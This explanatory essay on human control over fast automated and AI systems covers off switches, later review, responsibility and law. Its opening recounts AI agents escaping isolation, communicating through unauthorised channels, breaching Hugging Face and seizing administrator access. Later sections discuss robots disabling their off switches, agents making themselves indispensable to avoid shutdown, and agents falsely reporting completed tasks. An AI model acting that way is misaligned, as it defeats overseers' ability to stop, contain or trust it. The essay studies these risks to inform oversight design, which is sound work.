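In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. It had a working off switch and could have used it safely. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

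Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and that about 700 of these joined the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

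Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and began stopping the test runs that day. On 20 July it connected the activity to the attack and informed Hugging Face. These dates come from OpenAI, since METR's investigation did not cover how the company detected or responded to the attack.

By the time OpenAI began to stop the runs, the main attack had been over for about six days. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies made contact. METR found that many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, but does not know why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have ended those runs to stop it. Detection took about eight days, counted from 11 July. Even if OpenAI had halted every agent within a millisecond of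 the alert on 19 July, the break-in at Hugging Face would still have happened.

The stop may have reduced the damage to OpenAI itself. From 13 July the agents had also turned back to the company's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials. But halting one set of agents does not remove what they have left behind for others to use. The article also reports that, in a separate test run on 19 July, another model used key material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access.

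OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to a test run but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

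Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. But the formula for stopping on suspicion suggests that the threshold should have been low, because a needless stop would have delayed an internal test, while a missed fault could harm other companies.

It is less certain that a stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI stopped its tests shortly afterwards. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the company took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. It repaired the weaknesses it knew of and resumed its security tests on 7 July, but the leaders who handled the incident did not understand that agents had been communicating with one another. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to communicate and were back on the internet.

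OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that work at the speed of the agents, which would mean automating some of the stopping. OpenAI's technical report argues that the protections on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had left them off to measure everything the models could do. If the report is right, detection took so long because of a choice about monitoring, not because the agents' speed made the delay unavoidable.

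### Will the system allow people to stop it?

Frankfurt's driver doesn't have to worry that the car will disconnect its own brakes. But a machine that pursues a goal might have an incentive to disable its off switch, even if nobody has given it an instinct for self-preservation. For example, a machine assigned to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has turned it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot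 waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, and the robot does better by letting her decide.

This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the human less reliable. With the numbers above, and a human who errs equally often in both directions, waiting is still better if she is wrong less than about 46% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model and finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot that is certain of her preferences will disable its switch.

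Speed makes this worse in two ways. First, a person with little time and information will choose wrongly more often, so a robot built this way has less reason to defer to her. Second, the game assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting, but a system whose value lies in acting within milliseconds loses some of that value with every wait. The human in the game also decides before anything happens, which is closer to approving an action than to switching off a system that is already running.

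Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what a person would need from a system to rely on shutting it down. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. It is *obedient* if it shuts down itself and any other agents it has created whenever a person tells it to. It ensures *vigilance* if the person always tells it to shut down when she should expect, from the information she has, that letting it continue would be worse than stopping it. It is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave people no worse off, on average, than some neutral level. They prove that a system with all three properties does people no harm on average.

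The proof is useful only if its conditions are realistic, and one of them, vigilance, is hard to secure with a fast system. Carey and Everitt note that their approach requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Vigilance also depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows very little can count as vigilant while a disaster unfolds, because nothing she knows gives her a reason to stop the system. The alternative they discuss is a system that shuts itself down when it should, without waiting for an instruction. That removes the need for supervision, but people then have to rely on the system to stop at the right time.

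URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR assessment, states that AI agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

### Systems that nobody wants to stop

An obedient system can still be very hard to stop if too many people depend on it. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant person has good reason to leave it on if turning it off would do great damage. They added the condition of caution to rule this out.

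Organisations can create the same problem without any scheming by the machine. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has dismissed the analysts who used to screen payments by hand, and its rules forbid unscreened payments. If the manager turns the filter off, every card the bank has issued stops working, at a cost of $3 million. A faulty filter still does $2,000 of harm a minute, and she still needs 15 minutes to investigate. She should now stop the filter at once only if she is more than 99% sure that it is faulty, whereas 50% was enough before the dismissals. Her reluctance is reasonable because the bank has given up every other way of screening payments.

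The bank can make a stop less disruptive by keeping some analysts in practice, or by building a switch that turns the filter off for one region or one type of payment. It can also rehearse by turning the filter off for ten minutes on a quiet night every month. It will then learn how long a stop takes and what breaks, and staff will get practice before they need to do it in an emergency. Managers are tempted to skip rehearsals because each one lets a few thefts through.

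The manager also has a personal reason to wait longer than the formula recommends, unless the bank has told her in advance that it will support a stop made on reasonable suspicion. If she stops a filter that was working, her decision will leave thousands of customers unable to pay at the till, whereas if she waits and the filter is faulty, people may blame the software for most of the loss.

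## Whether a reviewer or switch-holder can be held responsible

People often want a human in charge of a machine so that someone will answer for what it does, even if that person can do little to improve its behavior. Wagner suggests that this is partly why self-driving cars still have drivers. Having a driver assures the public that someone is looking after their safety and that a specific person will be liable after a crash. But a driver can be liable for a crash she had no real chance to prevent.

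### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for a growing class of machines, nobody can justly take the blame. Ordinarily, a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If someone lights a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down when machines learn:

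1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict a particular output.
3. Supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine has information that people lack, or because it works too fast and with too many variables.
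4. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for that output.

In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from passenger traffic where to wait. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. The wait isn't an ordinary defect either, since making errors is part of how the machine learns.

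The second premise is about learning, and only the third involves speed. Matthias writes that when a program follows fixed instructions, every error is the programmer's. Knight Capital's router sent orders too fast for anyone to check, but it did not learn, and people could have foreseen the danger of leaving old, untested code on a server. A system can therefore be too fast to supervise without creating a responsibility gap.

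The conclusion also depends on describing the outcome very narrowly. A bank can't predict which customer its fraud filter will wrongly block tomorrow, but after an audit it knows that about one block in ten is wrong. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, a given lift could still make an error, so we can't use the figure to decide who is responsible. But we hold a drunk driver responsible even though she doesn't know whom she will hit, because she knows the kind of harm she is risking. After the audit, someone at the bank is likewise responsible for running a known risk.

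### The reviewer, the switch-holder and the deployer

One can identify the responsible person by applying the tracing condition, which requires that a system's actions be traceable to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

Suppose the filter wrongly blocks a card on Monday, and the customer loses $400 because she can't pay for a flight. On Tuesday a clerk reviews the case with the full record and the power to lift the block, but carelessly leaves it in place. On Friday a bill payment fails and the customer has to pay a $30 late fee. The clerk can be held responsible for the late fee but not for the $400, which was lost before she saw the case. If the bank had instead shown her only the filter's score and given her twenty seconds to decide, whoever organised her work would be mainly responsible for the late fee.

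Reviewers can become responsible for later errors as they learn more. An auditor who discovers that the filter blocks customers of a particular supermarket can't be held responsible for earlier blocks, but she can be for later ones if she keeps the discovery to herself. Once she reports it, a manager who could correct the filter but doesn't becomes responsible. Review can therefore give people the foresight that Matthias finds missing, but only for errors the system has not yet made.

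The manager who holds the off switch can be held responsible only for harm that occurs after she could have known about it and acted. The faulty update, for example, cost customers $2,000 a minute. They lost $80,000 before she knew of any problem, $30,000 while she was deciding, and $10,000 while technicians shut the filter down. She can be held responsible for at most the $30,000, and only if she had good enough reason to stop the filter at once. If an output does all its damage within a second, she can't be held responsible for any of it unless she already had reason to switch the system off.

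What she "could have known" includes any warning she ignored. If an alarm had reached her after ten minutes and she had dismissed it, she would also have to answer for the next 30 minutes, which account for $60,000. But the alarm has to be recognisable as one. Knight's staff didn't read the 97 e-mails that mentioned the router before trading began, and Knight had never designed them as alerts. Whoever decided how the firm would monitor its systems is partly responsible for that failure.

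The person who decided to deploy the system is usually better placed to answer for the original act, because she had time to think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such decisions to settling an important matter by tossing a coin. Whoever tosses the coin knows the method is random and can't blame the coin for the result. A head of payments who launches a filter knowing that it will wrongly block 10,000 payments a month has accepted those blocks, even if she doesn't know whom they will affect. If she could have tested the filter but didn't bother, she isn't excused by not knowing how many payments it would wrongly block.

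Sometimes a careful deployer can't be held responsible for what happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss collision-avoidance systems, which steer an aircraft away from another when there is only a split second to react. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he doesn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for it. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he made the proper checks and the design was at fault, responsibility may pass to the designers, who also have a duty to make such checks possible.

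According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), naming a manager as responsible does not satisfy the tracing condition if the manager neither understands the system nor can change it. The book gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. When the shop denied someone food, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility, so the system failed the condition.

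### Moral crumple zones

After an accident, the public often blames the human operator closest to the machine, even if she barely controlled it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the computer's usual protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and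 the warning returned. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators named several causes, including the pilots' responses, their training and how the system gave them feedback. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

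Elish finds the same tendency in aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although a computer may control it for most of the flight. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

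The pilots of flight 447 made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to correct it. She objects to blaming them alone for the crash. She writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, caused massive overdoses. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction was that patients reported pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

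This comparison suggests that people who hold an off switch are especially exposed to blame. On the day of an accident, reporters looking for a cause will find someone who pressed the switch too late. It may take months to establish whether she had any information that would have given her reason to press it earlier.

Restricting what operators can do may make a system safer, but it also makes them less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes this as a dilemma. The restrictions weaken the causal link between operators' actions and an accident, and in extreme cases leave them as scapegoats. Yet organisations often introduce human oversight so that someone is genuinely responsible.

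### What the human can change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify set-ups by how much the result depends on the human. They treat the human as an *oracle*, a term from the theory of computation for something outside a program that the program can consult. Let *x* be the case the machine has to decide, *g* and *h* be steps the machine carries out, and *f* be whatever the human does with the material she receives.

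| Set-up | Output | Example: a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | *g*(*x*), or nothing if the human stops the machine | It shows the driver one route to accept or reject |
| Endpoint action | *f*(*g*(*x*)) | It shows several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | *h*(*x*, *a*₁, *a*₂, …), where each *a* is a human answer that can shape later questions | It works out times, stops and roads with the driver step by step |

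A question to the human counts only if different answers can lead to different results, and halting the machine doesn't count as an answer. An off switch alone is therefore trivial monitoring, although Chiodo and colleagues still consider the power to stop a machine crucial for safety. Approving or rejecting a single proposal is also trivial monitoring, though Baum and Laux would call the person who approves it a gate. A reviewer who arrives the next day is not part of the computation, because the machine has already finished.

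These labels depend on what counts as an output. If a bank's analyst rejects a proposed block, the machine produces no block and the payment goes through. This looks like trivial monitoring if only a block counts as an output, but if "pay" and "block" both count, the analyst has chosen between them.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring doesn't meet the demands of European law for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. They cite a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. Bank staff formally made the final decision on each loan, but they relied so heavily on the score that the court treated the scoring itself as a solely automated decision. In the terms of the classification, an endpoint action had become trivial monitoring. A program could replace the person making the final decision if the bank accepts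 every applicant above a certain score and rejects everyone below it.

The same paper uses a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 to show how blame can fall on someone who merely monitors. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it struck a pedestrian. It had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified her for most of that time, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise a pedestrian who was not at a crossing. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. Uber's software had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which, Elish reports, would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet criminal liability fell on the driver, not Uber. She can fairly be held responsible for looking away, but Uber had built a system that depended on her never doing so.

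Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But they say that more frequent exchanges between human and machine, while making it easier to explain the steps that led to a result, make it harder to determine whose contribution caused a failure. Even a complete log may not settle this, because each answer affects the next question, which affects how the human sees the case. With an endpoint action, by contrast, one identifiable person makes the final choice.

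They call the trade-off unavoidable, but they support this with argument, not a mathematical proof. The trade-off also concerns only who contributed what. The tracing condition requires understanding as well, and someone who makes the final choice from an unexplained score is easy to identify but may understand very little. A set-up that clearly identifies who made the final choice can therefore make it easy to blame the wrong person. Involved interaction could give that person more understanding, but it needs several human answers for each decision, and a payment filter often has no time for even one.

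### Responsibility for running the risk

A company that blasts rock beside a road can't predict where every stone will land, but it can be held responsible for deciding to blast. Those who reject Matthias's conclusion can say the same about deploying a fast or learning system. Matthias partly agrees. He accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for a particular failure.

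The distinction matters when deploying the system was reasonable. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a tumour. A healthy patient who receives a false diagnosis may suffer badly, even though the designers made the better choice and disclosed the risk. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that suffering. Matthias notes that society bears the cost and blames nobody when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

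It is also unclear how long responsibility can be traced to the decision to deploy. If a bank's filter keeps learning for two years, it may behave in ways that no test before launch covered, and the manager who approved it may have left. Unless someone keeps deciding whether to go on running it, responsibility will rest on a judgment about the filter as it was at launch.

### Liability without fault

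Under *strict liability*, the law can make an organisation pay for harm even if nobody was at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A bank could therefore owe compensation for a wrong block that no employee saw or could have foreseen.

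Strict liability also gives the bank a reason to improve the filter. If the filter wrongly blocks 10,000 payments a month and the bank owes $20 for each, the bank could save up to $200,000 a month by reducing these errors. But if only one in ten wrongly blocked customers makes a claim, the bank owes just $20,000 and has less reason to improve the filter, unless it must also compensate those who don't complain.

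Victims may also struggle to prove that the output was wrong and caused their loss. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that a proposed EU directive on AI liability would have adapted court procedure to such problems of evidence. The European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and no successor is planned. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, but this duty doesn't by itself compensate anyone.

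Even reliable compensation doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. Compensation alone may be enough for a blocked card, but not for an unlawful killing in war, where people want to know whether someone committed a crime. A rich organisation may also treat compensation as a running cost and not fix the errors.

### Sharing responsibility

Several people may contribute to a failure that none of them caused alone. Chiodo and colleagues look to British court cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed some victims to asbestos, and doctors could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk. In 2006 the House of Lords divided the damages in proportion to each employer's share of the exposure. A law passed that year let victims claim the full amount from one employer, who could then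 seek contributions from the others.

Applied to an automated system, this approach could make a company pay for training its operators badly, overworking them, or using biased data, even if nobody can prove which of these caused a particular error. But courts, which could measure asbestos exposure in years, have no comparable unit for weighing a confusing screen against a tired operator or a badly chosen threshold.

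Calvert describes a model for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Such scores could draw attention beyond the driver to designers and regulators, who influence the car less directly. The scores would not by themselves show how to divide the blame, because blame also depends on how each person used the control they had.

Sharing responsibility can also leave nobody feeling obliged to act. A bank's programmers, clerks and directors may each do their own job properly while the filter keeps blocking the same customers. The bank as an organisation can compensate those customers, but they may still find nobody there who can explain the decision and has the power to change the filter.

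## When later review and an off switch are not enough

Davidovic lists five reasons people want human control over automated systems: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. She argues that it is unhelpful to call for human control in general without saying which purpose it should serve, because different purposes require a person at different points in the process. Control after the event comes too late to serve some of these purposes.

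### What the control is for

Davidovic thinks that if the purpose of human control is safety, evidence alone should decide where in the process the person belongs. Later review and an off switch can be enough if the harm builds up slowly or can mostly be repaired, but not if a single output can do grave and permanent damage.

Davidovic distinguishes responsibility from accountability, which may require only knowing why a system made one decision rather than another. A later review can establish that if the organisation has kept the records, and sometimes a tool that explains the system's outputs is enough. Responsibility requires a person, and someone who first sees a case after the system has acted can't answer for what it did. Davidovic adds that an organisation has some freedom to choose who is responsible, and that even an arbitrary choice may be enough if it is clear. Assigning responsibility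 arbitrarily is plausible for legal liability but much less so for blame.

Consent has to come before the act. A patient cannot consent to an operation after it is over, although she may be glad it happened. People can contest a decision afterwards, but a challenge loses value with time. One of Davidovic's examples is software that advises on parole. Prisoners should be able to challenge its assessment of them, but a prisoner who wins after eight months has already spent those months in prison. Democratic engagement also includes a say in the rules themselves. Voters can demand new rules after a scandal, but they had no say in the decisions that caused it.

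The last purpose Davidovic lists, institutional stability, may require only the appearance of control. A self-driving car might keep a human backup because pedestrians trust the car more with one, even if the backup doesn't reduce accidents. She leaves open whether that is a good reason. Until the first serious accident, an off switch that nobody could use in time would serve this purpose as well as one that worked.

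Later control serves dignity less well than it serves the other purposes of human control. If a person's dignity requires that a human consider her case before a machine harms her, no review or shutdown afterwards can meet that requirement.

One system usually has to serve several of these purposes. A benefit office that reviews its decisions after six months may be able to account for all of them, even though some people whose benefits it wrongly stopped have already lost their homes.

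### When a correction comes too late

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that later review of an AI agent's irreversible actions is not enough if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In such cases, it argues, people must be able to intervene while the agent is working. Its examples of irreversible actions are sending e-mails to outsiders, carrying out financial transactions, changing a company's live databases and putting new code into service.

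Both parts of this test matter. Nobody can unsend an e-mail, but most e-mails do no harm, so requiring approval for each one would be absurd. A company that loses its own money to a fraudster may also suffer an irreversible loss without any threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company still has good reason to want more than later review, even if the test doesn't require it.

The limits of later review are easy to calculate. If a share *p* of decisions are wrong and each wrong one does harm *W*, the average harm per decision is *pW*. Review removes the share *qsv* of it, the product of the shares of errors seen, errors corrected and harm undone, and leaves

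*pW*(1 − *qsv*).

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and one payment in 2,000 goes to a fraudster. The average payment is $4,000, so fraud costs $2 per payment. Even a reviewer who finds every fraud the same evening can recover only 30% of the money, because the thieves have already moved the rest, so the company still loses $1.40 per payment. If a clerk instead must approve each payment and spots 80% of the frauds, the loss falls to 40 cents, plus perhaps 50 cents for her time. But if the average payment is $40, the same fraud rate costs only two cents per payment, so paying the clerk to check would cost more than it saved.

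A system's designers can also make some actions reversible. For example, an e-mail program can wait ten seconds before sending a message, so that the user can still cancel it. Nannini and colleagues recommend undo functions where technically possible, confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, and limits on the agent's autonomy that the organisation using it can adjust. Prompts suit rare and important actions best, since Anthropic's testers became less careful as the number of requests grew.

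Prompts also delay work, which tempts organisations to remove them. Nannini and colleagues propose that only the steps that depend on the held action should wait. If an agent organising a conference needs approval to pay the deposit on a hall, it can keep comparing hotels, but it shouldn't send invitations with the hall's address. Once someone has approved the deposit, the system should check the waiting steps again before carrying them out, because the hall's price may have changed.

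Even for reversible actions, later review depends on truthful records. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which some deployed agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account would find nothing to correct. She has to compare it with a record the agent didn't write, such as a bank statement.

### A hearing before or after

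For decades, American courts have had to decide when a remedy may come after the harm. The US Constitution bars states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and the right to a benefit can count as property. So if an agency stops someone's benefits by mistake, courts must decide whether a later hearing and back payment are enough.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that later review was not enough when an agency stopped welfare payments. The agency had to hold a hearing first. It had to give the recipient its reasons in good time and let her question hostile witnesses and present her case orally to the person who would decide. The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, and the recipient could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one.

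Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in its opinion, Eldridge had first received these benefits in 1968 and filled in a questionnaire about his health in 1972. The authorities then stopped his payments without a hearing. By six votes to two, the Court held in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that *Goldberg* did not settle his case. Courts should instead weigh three factors:

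- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court thought disability payments differed from welfare because people did not have to be poor to receive them, and because the decision rested largely on medical reports, which officials could judge on paper. Eldridge could also respond in writing before the payments stopped, and get a full hearing and back pay afterwards. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after his payments stopped, harm that back pay would not have repaired.

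Courts weigh the three factors without putting figures on them, but an invented example shows how the weighing works. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 benefits a year, 15% of them wrongly, and each wrongful stop does $3,000 of harm that back pay can't repair. Prior hearings would reduce the wrongful stops from 1,500 to 500, preventing $3 million of harm. They would cost $2 million to hold, plus $8.5 million for an extra month's benefit of $1,000 to each of the 8,500 people who weren't entitled to it. On these figures the hearings are hard to justify. But if 85% of the stops were wrong, and hearings again reduced the wrongful stops to 500, they would prevent $24 million of harm at a cost of $3.5 million.

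The answer therefore depends heavily on the error rate. An agency that has never audited its software doesn't know that rate, so it can't honestly say that a later remedy is enough.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc.* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, applied these cases to MiDAS, the automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan of benefit fraud. The court refused to dismiss a claim against six officials. At that stage the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. They found that people had a significant interest in their benefits, wages and tax refunds, and that the risk of error was profound. (They relied on the alleged error rate of 93%, but the 85% from the complete review would hardly have changed the result.) The state's interest in saving money did not remove the need for adequate notice before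 it took people's property.

The officials replied that anyone accused could appeal. The Sixth Circuit answered that a later remedy alone is not enough when the loss results from an established state procedure. A later remedy may be enough when an official does something random and unauthorised, because the state can't hold a hearing before an act it can't predict.

This distinction matters for automated systems because a program applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a clerk who breaks the rules may do so once. The agency also chose to install the program, so what it does as designed is almost by definition established procedure. It is less clear how the distinction applies to an unintended software fault. Neither side in the Michigan case claimed that the officials' actions were random and unauthorised, so the judges didn't consider the question.

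The officials won the next appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (Sixth Circuit, 2023). By then only four plaintiffs and two supervisors remained, and the evidence showed that none of the plaintiffs had lost benefits they were receiving at the time. The agency had accused them over past payments, sent them notices and allowed 30 days to object. It took their money, or refused them new benefits, months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, so the supervisors had *qualified immunity*, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

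The court did not decide whether the notices and questionnaires were constitutional, and the appeal did not cover whether people had received them. The judges said they stood by the 2019 ruling. Together, the rulings suggest that how fast a program decides matters less than whether the person affected can object before the decision does her any harm.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This amounts to a prohibition with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

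Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She can do all of this after the decision has taken effect, so Article 22 allows later review as a safeguard in these cases. It sets no general deadline by which the intervention must reverse the harm.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 14 covers both an off switch and changing outputs afterwards, but it doesn't require approval for every output. According to Nannini and colleagues, whether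 people must be able to intervene before an action depends on the risk that remains without such intervention.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 allows EU or national law to waive this check if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom. The oversight duty for biometric identification is therefore not absolute, although Nannini and colleagues describe it that way.

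*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes too much about what is technically possible. The overseer of an AI agent can override or reverse its actions only if she can follow them in real time and someone can halt or undo them. For example, a right to reverse a payment is of little use if the money is already gone.

The abilities that the Act requires of an overseer are also hard to verify. A regulator can see that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she would notice an error. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, at least, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output.

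None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Even then, the Act might not cover a European version of MiDAS. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only execute rules written entirely by people. MiDAS used logic trees that the agency had programmed. A system like that could do enormous damage without legally counting as AI, although the GDPR would still apply.

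The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, advises EU institutions on doing more than the minimum. It is a self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance. It recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary measures or the withdrawal of funds, and that institutions have a procedure for settling disagreements between them. Staff should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while they oversee a system. They should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a problem, without fear of reprisal.

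The checklist also recommends auditing a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%. That is sensible for an office with a few hundred cases a month. A company that makes 10 million decisions a day would need about 1,040 full-time reviewers to do this, but a random sample of a few thousand cases would estimate its error rate almost as well.

### Machines that decide to kill

Dignity, the purpose that later control can't serve, is central to the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued before the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing someone can be justified only if a human has treated her life as a reason not to do it. A machine checks whether its sensor data match a description. If it then fires, nobody has considered the life of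 the person it kills, even if she was a lawful target and a soldier would have fired too.

If this is right, accuracy, an investigation and an off switch cannot solve the problem, which is that no person exercised judgment before the shot.

Critics reply that ordinary weapons often kill without such judgment. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away doesn't consider each soldier in it. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner, or whoever gave the order, has at least judged that this trench may be attacked now. An autonomous weapon that searches a wide area for days may kill people whose presence nobody considered. But the difference is then one of degree, and the argument would permit an autonomous weapon confined to a small area for a few minutes.

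A second objection is that human soldiers also kill out of fear, anger or boredom, and someone wrongly killed is no better off because the killer was human. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakenly killed three civilians in circumstances where soldiers would have killed ten. Civilians who didn't know whether they would be among the victims would presumably choose the weapon. Supporters of the dignity argument have to say either that protecting dignity justifies seven more deaths or that saving enough lives matters more than dignity. These numbers are invented, and anyone who relies on this objection needs evidence that real weapons would perform this well outside tests.

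The argument also challenges existing practice. If dignity requires someone to think about the person who will die, an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds, having checked only that the target is male, hardly meets that requirement. On this view, a rule that only requires human approval is inadequate because it doesn't ensure that the person approving the strike gives it enough thought.

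The dignity argument applies mainly to weapons aimed at people, since shooting down an unmanned missile offends nobody's dignity. Where it applies, it supports requiring human judgment before an attack, regardless of the weapon's error rate.

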